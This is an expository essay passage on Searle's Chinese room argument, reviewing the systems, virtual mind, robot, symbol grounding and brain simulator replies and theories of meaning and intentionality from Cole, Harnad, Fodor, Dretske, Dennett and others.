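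The philosopher John Haugeland objected in 2002 that Searle cannot settle the matter by putting himself in the place of whatever runs the program. When Searle imagines memorizing the rules, he imagines consciously carrying out the operations that are supposed to produce another mind. If they do, that other mind understands Chinese, and there is no reason why the person carrying them out should. David Chalmers argued similarly in 1996. He described the operator as a "demon" who merely helps causes lead to their effects, and suggested that we might regard the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". In his view, the organization that produces the demon's experiences is distinct from the one that would produce the Chinese speaker's.

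Tim Maudlin's support is more surprising, because he was attacking computationalism himself. In his 1989 paper, which describes a computer built from buckets of water, he argued mainly against the claim that such a machine could have phenomenal consciousness, or experience as it feels to the one who has it. Yet he thought Searle's argument failed. Citing Minsky and Sloman and Croucher, he wrote that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds at the same time. He also said that Searle had not adequately answered this criticism.

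### Cole's Chinese and Korean speakers

Cole developed the virtual mind reply in papers of 1991 and 1994, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail. Cole notes that Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people in restaurants, but Searle wants his conclusion to cover programs that could pass the hardest Turing test. These would have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers would not be Searle's. They might give a different height and breakfast from his, and his opinion of Mao would not affect what he wrote. Cole says that none of Searle's traits contributes to the answers except his industriousness, so if anyone means these answers, it is someone other than Searle.

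This also changes Searle's comparison between the English and the Chinese questions. Cole would say that the man *writes* both sets of answers but is the author of only the English ones. If so, we are comparing the man with either another person or nobody, and we can no longer tell which from his ignorance of Chinese.

Cole then imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The two sets of answers display different knowledge, memories, beliefs and desires. In the Chinese answers the speaker denies knowing any Korean, and in the Korean answers the speaker denies knowing any Chinese. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that there is real understanding behind both. We can then reason as follows:

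1. The Chinese speaker does not know Korean, and the Korean speaker does.
2. Nobody can both know Korean and not know it, so these are two minds.
3. There is only one operator and only one system.
4. Two different minds can't both be the same operator, or both be the same system.

The system could still be just one of the two minds, but choosing the Chinese speaker or the Korean speaker would be arbitrary because both have the same status in the program. Cole concludes that neither mind is the operator or the system. He takes this to suggest that minds and persons in general are more abstract than the physical things that realize them.

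The weak point in Cole's argument is the assumption that two sets of answers mean two minds. A novelist who knew both languages could answer letters in Chinese as one character and in Korean as another, and each character could deny knowing the other's language. The letters would look just like the answers in Cole's example, though one person wrote them all. To rule this out, we would have to look at the program. If the Chinese and Korean answers draw on separate stores of information, and nothing has access to both, it is hard to see who could be pretending. If they draw on a common store, the novelist is a better comparison.

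The video game example has a related problem. A character in a game understands Chinese only in the game's story. The example shows how one machine can produce two incompatible sets of traits, but both sets are fictional, and supporters of strong AI need the understanding to be real.

Cole's case therefore supports the claim that if running the program produced understanding of Chinese, the operator would not be the one who understood. This is enough to undermine Searle's inference, because the operator would report the same ignorance whether or not there was a Chinese speaker. But the case does not show that there would be one. Rapaport says he is generally sympathetic to Cole's arguments and tries to clarify and extend them in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, which began as spoken comments on Cole's work at a philosophy meeting in April 1990.

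### Harnad and Penrose against virtual minds

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle against both replies. In a 1989 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he wrote that the Chinese room argument "certainly works against the most common rejoinder", the systems reply. He took the issue to be whether the *program* can be said to understand when it simulates activities that seem to require understanding. In a 1992 published exchange, "Virtual Symposium on Virtual Minds", he argued against Pat Hayes and Don Perlis. Perlis pressed an argument for virtual minds that he said he had derived from Maudlin. Harnad dismissed such minds as a desperate resort to metaphysics.

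Harnad appears to follow Searle in tying understanding to consciousness, which helps explain his impatience. Someone who thinks of understanding as a set of abilities can easily attribute it to a system, just as we say that a company sells pyjamas. But if understanding has to be conscious, a virtual mind would be a second subject of experience, and memorizing a very long list of rules seems a strange way to create one.

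The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made a similar objection in 2002, using a version of the story in which the room is the size of India and many people share the processing. He found it very implausible that there could be "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" associated with carrying out the algorithm that did not impinge on the consciousness of the person doing it. Penrose also argues separately that computation could not account for consciousness, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. Chalmers and others have disputed this argument.

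Penrose's objection, like Professor Zarubin's joke about "machine superthoughts" hanging over the Moscow stadium, expresses disbelief in a virtual mind without giving an argument against it. A virtual mind does sound implausible, but Penrose accurately describes what supporters of the reply already say, which is that such a mind would not impinge on the operator's consciousness, just as Cole's consciousness would not impinge on that of his neurons.

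Still, the disbelief is partly justified, because anyone who claims that a second mind exists in the man's head, and that he could never notice it, must give a reason to believe in it. The obvious reason is the quality of the answers, which Searle has already refused to accept as evidence. Critics who say only that there *might* be a second mind do not need to give such a reason, because Searle claimed to have ruled that mind out.

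### Whether syntax might suffice in some possible world

Shaffer thinks that the usual systems replies beg the question. In one version, the critic looks more closely at the story and decides that the man does understand Chinese in some important sense. In the other, the critic grants that the man does not understand Chinese but says that the room does. Shaffer argues that in both versions the critic just asserts that operations with the same structure as a native speaker's must amount to understanding, and gives no reason to believe that syntax could be enough.

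Shaffer's own version requires only that this be possible. It rests on an imagined world in which a law of nature makes meaning emerge from sufficiently rich syntax. The law could apply to the room as easily as to the man inside it, and Shaffer notes that this world might even be ours. To rule out such a world, Searle would have to show that this emergence is impossible, but Shaffer sees no contradiction in it.

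Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, answers that Shaffer has misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, and that Searle's argument does not contain the error. The scope of a word like "must" is the part of the sentence it governs, and a sentence can be true or false depending on that scope. "Bachelors must be unmarried" is true if it means that nobody could be a married bachelor, but false if it means that each bachelor is a man who could never have married.

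If Searle's claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics means that syntax does not guarantee meaning in every possible world, Shaffer's world is no counterexample. Meaning arises there from syntax together with a special law, and the same syntax without the law would mean nothing. This reading fits Searle's habit of saying that a program is not sufficient "by itself".

But this reading helps Searle less than it seems to, because he also calls it an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. Brains presumably produce minds because of the laws of nature, so "sufficient" must here mean sufficient given those laws. If programs were sufficient in the same sense, programmed computers would understand things in our world, which is what supporters of strong AI wanted to establish. We cannot learn from Shaffer's story whether there is such a law. Nor can we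 learn it from Searle's, unless the man's failure to understand Chinese is evidence about the whole system, and Copeland and Cole have given good reasons to doubt that it is.

### An experiment with letters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one attempt to test the virtual mind reply on real people, which Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a small set of elements that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide much like ordinary numbers. The five remainders after division by 5 form such a field, where 3 plus 4 equals 2 because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. If the letters A to E stand for 0 to 4, this becomes the rule that D and E give C, which someone could learn without knowing that it had anything to do with addition.

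Kaernbach presented the inputs, rules and outputs as letters in this way. The participants first used a table of rules and eventually internalized them, as Searle's man does with his ledger. Those who weren't told what the letters meant learned to apply the rules but did not explicitly report any knowledge of their meaning. So far, this agrees with what Searle says about himself.

Kaernbach looked for understanding that the participants could not report by comparing their reaction times with those of an informed control group. If something in the uninformed participants grasped the arithmetic, one might expect them to be fast and slow on the same problems as the control group. The correlation between the two groups was quite high, but he attributed it to memory load and to response priming, in which an earlier response makes a later one faster. Both are effects of handling the symbols, and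 he found no evidence of tacit knowledge of what the symbols meant.

The experiment is a reasonable test of whether people who learn rules for symbols also pick up the meaning without noticing, but a much less direct test of virtual minds. A virtual mind would be distinct from the participant, so there is no particular reason to expect its knowledge to affect how fast the participant responds. The task was also tiny, whereas Minsky and Cole were discussing programs that could sustain a conversation. They could agree that a table of letters creates no mind. Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret, because the participant, rather than a virtual mind, could have had the tacit knowledge of arithmetic.

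### Whether anything in the room understands

None of this gives us a reason to believe that the room contains a Chinese speaker. Copeland criticizes an inference, Maudlin points to a possibility, and Cole says who the speaker would not be. Kurzweil does say that the system understands, but only because he takes its performance to settle the question. A functionalist can offer a better reason, which is that understanding consists in certain causal roles and the running program fills them. This reason does not depend on the thought experiment, and it is as strong as the case for functionalism.

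Searle has the heavier burden of proof, because he presented the room as a refutation. He wanted to show that no program could understand, not just that nobody had yet shown that one could, and he started from the fact that he would not understand Chinese. He therefore has to rule out every other candidate, and he has not ruled out a system or a virtual mind whose understanding the operator does not share.

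Searle still has an argument that does not depend on the operator's testimony. The man doesn't understand the Chinese word for hamburger because he has only its shape and some rules about other shapes. A ledger and scratch paper add more shapes and rules. If these can't connect the word with hamburgers for the man, it is fair to ask how they could for the system, or for a virtual mind that consists only of the running of the program. Attributing the understanding to either of them instead of the man does not explain the connection.

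## Whether contact with the world would supply meaning

One way to connect the Chinese word for hamburger with hamburgers is to put the computer in a robot that can see hamburgers and pick them up. The computer would then have more than the shapes of symbols and rules about those shapes. Searle calls this the robot reply and traces it to Yale, where Schank worked.

### The robot reply and Searle's answer

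Supporters of the robot reply imagine putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The computer would operate the robot so that it does something very much like walking, hammering nails, eating and drinking. They say this robot, unlike Schank's computer, would really understand.

Supporters of the robot reply concede more to Searle than supporters of the systems reply do. They agree that a computer shut up in a room does not know what words mean, but they think a robot might. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or tasted one, or at least heard people describe hamburgers in terms of things we have seen and tasted. A robot might learn what hamburgers are as a child does. Boden, Dennett, Fodor, Rey and the roboticist Hans Moravec have all endorsed some version of this reply, as has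 Harnad, who defended Searle against the systems reply.

Searle answers by imagining himself in the computer's place inside the robot. He still has Chinese symbols and rules in English, but some of the symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out control the motors in the robot's arms and legs. He knows nothing about the camera or the motors. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the camera's signals reach him as binary digits on a ticker tape in a corner of the room.

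Suppose someone holds a hamburger in front of the robot and asks in Chinese what it is. The operator receives a string of digits on the tape, looks up the mark that goes with it, and passes that mark out. The robot then says the Chinese word for hamburger. Following another rule, the operator sends out a different string, and the robot's hand closes around the bun. To people watching, the robot has recognized a hamburger and taken it, but the operator has only done more matching and copying. He does not see the camera's image, and he does not intend to move the robot's arm. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states at all, and that the operator has none of the relevant ones.

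Searle is right that the man learns nothing about hamburgers from the tape. But his conclusion about the robot depends on the inference from the man to the system, which Copeland criticized, and that inference looks weaker in the robot's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer that it sees its old friend Shakey, while Searle, if we telephoned him with the same question in English, might complain about seeing the same four walls. If the robot smashed much of Tokyo, Searle would not be guilty of it. So Searle is not the one seeing Tokyo, though this does not show that anyone else is.

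Rey combined the systems and robot replies in 1986. He noted that the isolated room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who senses and acts in the world. A person's mental states can be caused by things such as hamburgers and can cause actions such as biting into them. A functionalist who counts these causes and effects as part of a state's causal role never had a reason to expect the isolated room to understand.

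### Fodor and Crane on the missing connection

Fodor made the best-known rejoinder to Searle's answer in his 1980 commentary. He thought that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. According to Fodor, a connection that runs through a man sitting in the robot's head is not the right one, and Searle wrongly inferred from this that no connection would work. Similarly, a lamp that stays dark when joined to a battery with string might still light if joined with something else.

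This is logically correct, but the man does the same job as the computer he replaces. So if a connection through a man following rules is the wrong kind, Fodor needs to explain why a connection through a processor following the same rules would be better. He admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were. By 1991 he had moved away from the robot reply and was arguing instead that the man does not run the program at all.

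Fodor may also have conceded too much by granting that the man spoils the connection between the robot's symbols and the world. A telegraph clerk can pass on a message about a shipwreck in a language he cannot read, and the message is still about the shipwreck when it arrives. Similarly, the man's ignorance need not prevent the robot's symbols from being about hamburgers. But a telegram has a reader who understands it, and the dispute is over whether the robot contains anything like a reader.

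The philosopher Tim Crane said in *The Mechanical Mind*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that if Searle had memorized the rules and data and also started acting in the world of Chinese people, he would plausibly soon realize what the symbols meant. Crane complained that Searle begs the question by just denying that thinking is formal symbol manipulation, though Crane thought the denial was correct. In Crane's view, neither the man in the room nor the room alone could understand Chinese, but if the outside world had some effect on the room, meaning "might begin to get a foothold".

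In Crane's example, a man walking around a Chinese city can see the hamburger when someone says the word, whereas the man inside Searle's robot sees only digits. Searle can accept that the first man would learn Chinese, because anyone can learn a language by living among its speakers. But this man already has a mind, eyes and the concept of a hamburger, and needs only a new word for it. His success shows only that contact with the world can give symbols meaning for someone who already understands things, while the robot reply needs to show that contact can produce understanding where there was none. Some researchers in developmental robotics have taken up this task by showing a robot an object from several angles while telling it the object's name.

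### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more strings, and you never reach anything you understand. He calls this a merry-go-round. His version of the problem does not need a man who understands English.

Harnad thinks that learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages from texts alone. They could do this because they already had a language and knew a good deal about the world, including what people in an ancient culture were likely to write about. But Harnad thinks you could never learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary, even if you also had the whole of Chinese literature.

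A computer that has only symbols is like a person trying to learn a first language from symbols alone. Searle's operator is better off because he already knows about restaurants. Given enough stories and patience, he might use that knowledge to work out that one mark means eating and another means paying. He would then understand the marks because he had broken a code, not because he was running the program.

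Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, states Harnad's challenge as the question how a system can acquire meaning for its symbols when the part that manipulates them is merely syntactic. Harnad's answer is to attach some of the symbols to things that are not symbols. He builds up to the word "zebra" in several stages:

1. When a horse comes into view, the system forms an internal copy of the pattern that the horse casts on its sensors. By comparing such copies, it can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are.
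2. These copies are not enough for recognizing horses, because there are too many of them and they shade into the patterns cast by mules and donkeys. The system therefore also needs a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the right names.
3. The word "horse" is the name of whatever sets off this detector. The system learns "stripes" in the same way.
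4. The system can now define a zebra in symbols alone, as a horse with stripes.

The Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" is "striped horse". Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognize one from this definition, because "zebra" gets its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes". Most words could get their meaning from definitions if a basic set got theirs from the senses.

Harnad thinks that picking out the objects words refer to is a large part of cognition, so connecting a camera to an ordinary symbol-processing program would not be enough to give its symbols meaning. His proposed system has no separate module for symbols. Its processing of the word "horse" depends partly on the word's shape and partly on the detector attached to the word.

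This suggests an answer to Searle's man with the ticker tape. The man can match the symbols, but he cannot do what the camera does, which is to convert the image of a hamburger into digits before anything reaches him. If the sensors are part of what understands, he has not done everything the system does, so his failure to understand is weaker evidence that the system doesn't understand. But a computer can simulate a neural network, so the man could also work through the horse detector by hand, given the digits. The only step he could not do is converting light into a signal, and it is hard to see why that step should make the difference between understanding and not understanding.

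Harnad does not claim that the internal copies mean anything by themselves. A copy of a horse's outline no more means a horse than a camera's image does. He proposed that we may treat a system's symbols as having their own meaning once the system can discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. He allowed that the system might still lack meaning as a person experiences it. He later gave this gap more weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2012 that the Chinese room shows that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, such as the feeling of understanding.

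In Harnad's later view, grounding would explain how a robot's word "hamburger" could pick out hamburgers, but not why understanding the word would feel like anything. Someone who thinks understanding has to be felt will agree with him that the robot reply is incomplete. Not everyone accepts that robots must lack feeling. In a 2016 paper cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tom Ziemke argues that a robot with layered systems for regulating its own body may ground emotion as well as meaning.

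### Whether robots have solved it

The AI researcher Luc Steels announced in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem "has been solved". He had in mind his own robots, which, as Müller describes them, have bodies and sensors and move without remote control once an experiment starts. They build networks that link objects, concepts and symbols, and use these networks to communicate about what is around them. The experimenters give the robots abilities but not the meanings of the symbols.

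Müller objects that a robot like Steels's is still a purely syntactic device of the kind Searle attacked. A model of some functions of language need not have the properties of language itself, just as "a model of lactation does not produce milk". By itself, this objection only repeats Searle's position, since Steels would say his robots use language rather than just model its use.

Müller also asks for whom the robots' exchanges are a success. Steels counts an exchange as a success when the robots manage to communicate, but the experimenters defined that goal and chose the settings that would achieve it. If a robot calls a ball a box, nothing goes wrong for the robot. Müller thinks that meaning requires a difference between the right and wrong use of a symbol, and that this difference requires a system with goals.

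Müller makes the same point against the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who wanted an artificial agent to acquire meaning without starting with any innate meaning or being given any from outside. One of their examples is a simple device that follows walls and associates symbols with its own internal states. Müller argues that if the device is trying to do something, it has goals, and these must have come from somewhere. If it has no goals, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and we have no reason to credit it with meaning. He also thinks that plants have goals, so having goals is not enough for meaning.

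Müller concludes that "grounding" covers two problems, which he models on David Chalmers's distinction between easy and hard problems of consciousness. The easy problem is how to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do, and Steels's robots are one answer to it. The hard problem is how anything physical gives rise to meaning. Müller considers the experience of understanding an elementary part of understanding, so he thinks that solving the hard problem of grounding would involve solving the hard problem of consciousness. Robotics does not address the hard problem of grounding, and he recommends working on the easy one.

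### What would make a state about kiwis

Many philosophers think meaning can be explained without a theory of consciousness. They hold that a state can be about something because of its causal connections, whether or not anyone feels anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two families of such theories, using the kiwi bird as its example.

According to internalist theories, a state gets its meaning from its connections to the system's other states. A state represents kiwis because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. "Flightless" might in turn consist of a sign for "not" attached to a representation of flying. These links form a kind of mental dictionary. Harnad would object that this is his merry-go-round again, though Rapaport holds that meaning can be built from syntax in roughly this way. A computer in a sealed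 room could have all these internal links, so the robot reply draws on externalist theories instead.

According to externalist theories, meaning depends on a system's connections with things outside it. Hilary Putnam argued for this view in 1981 by imagining a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that feeds it a virtual world. The brain might think in something that sounded like English, but its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it has never had anything to do with them. It therefore could not even wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. If Putnam is right, isolation would deprive a living brain, and not just a computer, of some meanings. Searle resisted this view and continued to think of meaning as subjective and tied to consciousness.

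Suppose an engineer builds a robot with a state, K, that switches on when a kiwi walks in front of its camera and causes the robot to print "kiwi". According to indicator theories like those Dennis Stampe and Fodor developed, K represents kiwis, roughly, because the presence of kiwis causes it in an appropriate way. It does not matter whether K is a state of a brain, an electrical circuit or a set of water pipes. The robot does not have to know that K means anything, and nobody outside has to interpret it. On this theory, building a machine whose states have meaning looks fairly easy.

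Indicator theories have trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose a hedgehog at dusk also switches K on. The robot seems to have mistaken a hedgehog for a kiwi. But if K represents whatever causes it, then it represents "kiwi or hedgehog at dusk", and the robot was right. A defender of the theory has to explain which causes fix the meaning of K and which produce errors. Fodor wrote extensively in the 1980s and 1990s about how a state would have to be connected to the world for the state to have meaning.

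Fred Dretske answered that a state needs the right history to have genuine content, and that learning and natural selection play a crucial role in producing such states. A robot might begin with no kiwi detector. At first K switches on for all sorts of things, but the robot adjusts after each round of feedback until K responds mostly to kiwis and has come to control the robot's behavior because of that. Responding to kiwis is now K's function, so K has malfunctioned when a hedgehog sets it off. Natural selection could do the same for an animal's detectors over many generations. This history provides the difference between right and wrong responses that Müller found missing.

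Dretske's theory is less favorable to the engineer's robot, whose K has a job only because the engineer gave it one. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, because we are the ones who add by using them. He held that the states of AI systems are generally counterfeits of mental states, as a counterfeit banknote may look exactly like a real one but did not come from the right place. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, however, his account apparently allows an artificial system to have real beliefs if it gets the right history by learning, even if it is not aware of having them.

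If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a molecule-for-molecule copy of you, this Swampman would walk into your house and talk about your friends. But on Dretske's theory he would have no beliefs about them, because beliefs require a history of learning or selection, which he would lack. Many people find this hard to accept. Searle could not accept it either, since he holds that exactly duplicating the causes of thought would duplicate the thought.

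Similarly, suppose we copy the finished program from the robot that learned about kiwis into a new robot of the same design. Both robots run the same program and respond to the same birds. On an indicator theory, their states have the same meaning. Dretske's theory could imply that only the first robot has a state that means *kiwi*, unless the copy somehow inherits the original's history. This distinction seems arbitrary, but either way, on Dretske's theory the program alone does not determine what the state means.

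### Original and derived intentionality

Searle has a general reason for rejecting all these theories as accounts of the mind. He distinguishes original intentionality, which a mental state has by itself, from derived intentionality, which a thing has only because someone interprets it. The sentence "Kiwis cannot fly" is about kiwis because English speakers use it that way, whereas your belief that kiwis cannot fly is about them without anyone interpreting it. According to Searle, a computer's symbols are like the sentence, and they seem to be about things only because programmers and users read meaning into them.

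The distinction seems right for sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Fodor among those who endorsed it, despite his many disagreements with Searle. The dispute is about which kind of intentionality the robot has. Someone who accepts an indicator theory can agree that there are two kinds and say that K has the original kind, because its connection with kiwis does not depend on an interpreter.

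The Stanford Encyclopedia supports this with the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is of Turing even if a viewer thinks it shows another man. Likewise, if a robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because of where it is, the sentence is about that robot even if a listener thinks it is about another one. An interpretation is a theory about what something means, and it can be wrong. Searle may therefore have confused meaning with the recognition of meaning. But nobody thinks that a photograph understands anything about Turing, so a robot would need more than this kind of aboutness to understand the word "hamburger".

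For Searle, the missing element is consciousness. He appears to think that a state has original intentionality only if it could be conscious. Chalmers noted in 1996 that although Searle first directed his argument against machine intentionality, his later writings make it clear that consciousness is the real issue. If so, Searle and his externalist critics are partly addressing different questions. The critics are explaining how a state can carry information about the world, while Searle is asking for a state that its owner could be aware of having.

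Dennett rejects the distinction and holds that all intentionality is derived, including our own. On his view, when we say that a person believes something, we are using a method of prediction, not describing an intrinsic property of the person. If you know that Anna wants a hamburger and believes that the café sells them, you can predict that she will go to the café without knowing anything about her neurons. If the same method predicts what a machine will do, the machine has beliefs in the only sense in which anything does. Dennett also argues that Searle confuses the claim that meaning cannot come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness* of meaning cannot.

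One objection is that derived intentionality has to derive from something. If Anna has beliefs only because someone attributes them to her, that person must have beliefs about Anna, and if those beliefs also depend on someone's attributing them, the regress never ends. Searle raised a related worry in 1980, arguing that the difference between the mental and the non-mental must be intrinsic to systems, since otherwise anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

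Dennett's emphasis on prediction is a reasonable answer to the worry about hurricanes. Saying that a hurricane wants to reach the coast adds nothing to the weather forecast, whereas we could hardly deal with Anna without supposing that she wants things. The observer does not decide which descriptions work. But this answer creates a problem for Dennett. If a fact about Anna makes the method work for her and not for hurricanes, it is tempting to say that her having beliefs consists in that fact, which does not derive from anyone's interpretation. The regress is harder for him to escape, because prediction is itself something that a being with beliefs does.

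How much the robot achieves depends on who is right in this dispute. On Dennett's view, a robot whose behavior we can predict by attributing beliefs to it has as much intentionality as we do. Searle's view implies that the robot has only the intentionality we attribute to it, even if it can name every bird in New Zealand. The causal theories fall between these views, since they allow the robot's states to have meaning of their own without the robot being conscious of that meaning.

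### Whether the robot vindicates strong AI

Searle says the robot reply "tacitly concedes" that cognition is more than manipulating formal symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. Crane admits this openly, and Fodor had made the same concession in 1980.

The concession is incompatible with strong AI as Searle defined it. Suppose that one computer runs a program in a robot, and an identical computer runs the same program in a sealed room, where a technician feeds in the same digits that the robot's camera produces. If the first computer understands "hamburger" and the second does not, then running the program is not enough for understanding. A supporter of strong AI could reply that both understand, but then the robot would be unnecessary. The robot reply works only if the connection to the world contributes something that the program does not.

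Searle could still lose the larger argument. Most people who hoped to build thinking machines would be delighted with a robot that understood Chinese, even if it needed a camera to do so. Searle would be right that nobody can create a mind just by designing programs, but an engineer could supply the missing causal powers by connecting the program to a camera. He thought those powers were like those of the brain's biology. A robot that understood because of its connections to the world would refute both this view and strong AI.

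Functionalism would remain tenable if the causal roles that define mental states extend beyond the brain or computer, but computationalism would have to change. Rey, for example, defends a theory on which thinking is computation over representations that are true or false of the world partly because of their causal relations to it. The computation explains how one thought leads to another, and the relations to the world help explain what the thoughts are about. On this theory the program is necessary to explain a mind but is not the whole explanation, a possibility that Searle said he had not ruled out.

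## Whether simulating a brain would be enough

Schank's programs stored facts about restaurants, and a robot body would connect those facts to actual hamburgers. Someone trying to build a machine that understands could instead leave out the stored facts and copy the brain. If a program reproduced everything that happens among a Chinese speaker's neurons while she follows a story, it is hard to say what the program would lack.

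### The brain simulator reply

Searle heard this reply at Berkeley and MIT. Its supporters imagine a program that simulates the actual sequence of firings at the synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another, in a native Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker answers questions about Chinese stories. The machine could even run many programs in parallel, since the brain presumably works that way too. If we deny that this machine understands the stories, they ask, don't we also have to deny that the Chinese speaker does?

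Such a program would look nothing like SAM. The rules in the original room deal with marks that stand for eating and paying, although the operator doesn't know it, while the rules in a brain simulation would deal with neurons. One rule might be to add up the numbers on the lines for neurons 12, 40 and 77, and to write 1 on the line for neuron 90 if the total is more than 5, and 0 otherwise. Probably no single line would stand for hamburgers. After billions of these steps, the numbers on certain lines would determine which Chinese characters he copied out.

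Searle thought the brain simulator reply was an odd one for a supporter of strong AI to make, because he took the whole idea of strong AI to be that we can understand the mind as a program without knowing how the brain works. That is a fair comment on the research programme, but the reply is still consistent with strong AI. Searle claims that no program is enough for understanding, so a single program that did produce understanding would refute him, and one that simulates the brain's workings is a natural candidate.

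### Water pipes and valves

To answer the reply, Searle gives the man in the room a set of water pipes instead of paper. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in his English program which valves to open and shut. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and after he has turned all the right taps, the Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He also denies that the two understand it together, because the man could memorize the layout, do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, and still not understand Chinese.

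The operator's ignorance matters much less here than it did in the room. In the room he carried out every step of the program himself, so one could at least argue that any understanding it produced ought to be his. In this case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he only helps a causal process along. A surgeon who keeps blood flowing to a Chinese patient's brain does not need to know Chinese either, and nobody would take the surgeon's ignorance as evidence about the patient.

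According to the encyclopedia, Searle's verdict now depends on the intuition behind Leibniz's mill, that waterworks don't understand things. Most people probably share this intuition, but Searle can't rely on it alone, because it applies just as much to brains, and he is sure that brains understand. In 2002, Kurzweil argued that a brain succeeds by manipulating neurotransmitter concentrations and other things that mean nothing in themselves, so by Searle's reasoning human brains can't understand either.

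If the man memorizes the pipes, the whole system is inside him, so his ignorance becomes relevant again. But Searle gave the same answer to the systems reply, and it depends on the same false principle, that no part of a person can do what the person can't.

Searle also explains why the pipes fail: the simulation copies only the formal structure of the firings, the pattern in which one follows another, and leaves out their power to produce mental states. He says the pipes show that a system can have the formal properties without the causal ones. They would show this if we already knew that the pipes understood nothing. But if we think so because we assume water lacks the brain's powers, it is circular to use the pipes as evidence that it lacks them.

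Searle's description also leaves it unclear how much the water does. If the man consults his program before he turns each tap, the pipes do little more than record his working. If he opens a few valves and the flow then opens others without him, the system is closer to a hydraulic brain, in which each junction acts on the next as synapses do. A functionalist could reasonably treat the two arrangements differently, since in the second the parts themselves have the causal roles of neurons.

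### A robot with a simulated brain

The combination reply, which Searle attributes to Berkeley and Stanford, combines the systems, robot and brain simulator replies. Its supporters imagine a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull. The computer's program simulates all the synapses of a human brain, and the robot behaves just like a person. They say that if we think of the robot as a single system, we would surely have to attribute intentionality to it.

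Searle agrees that we would attribute mental states to the robot, and he calls this rational and "indeed irresistible", provided that we know nothing more about it. He thinks the robot's behavior would be enough for us to do so and that the simulated synapses would add nothing. But we would be assuming that something inside the robot produced mental states like ours, and that these caused its behavior. If we then learned that a man in its head was matching meaningless symbols by the rules, we would drop the assumption and regard the robot as an ingenious mechanical dummy.

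Searle contrasts the robot with apes, monkeys and dogs. We attribute mental states to a dog because we can't otherwise make sense of its behavior and because we can see that it is made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, a nose and skin. We would attribute them to the robot too, until we learned that a formal program explained its behavior and that the physical properties of its materials were irrelevant.

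Searle is right that people often withdraw an attribution when they find out how a trick works. But an explanation in terms of small parts does not always compete with one in terms of beliefs. Physiologists may one day trace every movement of a dog to the firing of its neurons without mentioning what the dog wants, and few of us would conclude that it wants nothing. Searle would say that neurons are the right kind of stuff and a program isn't. If so, the dog differs from the robot because its material is similar to ours, not because only the robot's behavior can be fully explained mechanically. In 1986, Rey thought it was reasonable to attribute intentionality to the robot as a whole.

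### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle believes supporters of all these replies confuse simulation with duplication. Nobody thinks a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn down the neighborhood, or that a simulated rainstorm will drench us. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) adds that you can't run a car on a simulation of burning gasoline or digest a pizza with a program that simulates a stomach. He accepts that a computer could in principle simulate the chemistry of part of the brain accurately "down to the last synapse", but he doesn't see why that simulation should produce thoughts when the others produce no fire, rain or digestion.

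These examples show that a simulation of something need not be an instance of it, but they don't show that it never is. Consider a program that simulates a pocket calculator, with a picture of the keys on the screen. When we press 5, plus, 7 and equals, the picture shows 12, and we can use that number in our tax return. Unlike simulated rain, which can't water a garden, the simulated calculator does its job as well as a plastic one.

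Searle would not accept that a computer does arithmetic even when it gives the right total. If you type in "2 plus 2 equals?", he says, the computer will type out "4", but it has no idea that "4" means 4. In his 1990 article he says that the distinction between simulation and duplication applies as much to thinking about arithmetic as to feeling angst. Dretske similarly holds that when we use an adding machine, it is we who do the adding. The example therefore settles little about understanding, but it does show that a simulation can share some properties of the thing it simulates, such as reliably giving the right total.

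The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a different problem, that we can't always tell a simulation from a duplicate. Hearts are clearly biological, but an artificial heart could count as a simulated heart or as a real one made of other materials. Similarly, we can ask whether a person with artificial legs walks or just simulates walking.

These examples count against anyone who thinks that only living tissue can do a biological job, but not against Searle, who allows that other materials might do the brain's job. An artificial heart has the causal power we need from a heart because it pumps blood, whereas even the most accurate computer model of a heart pumps nothing.

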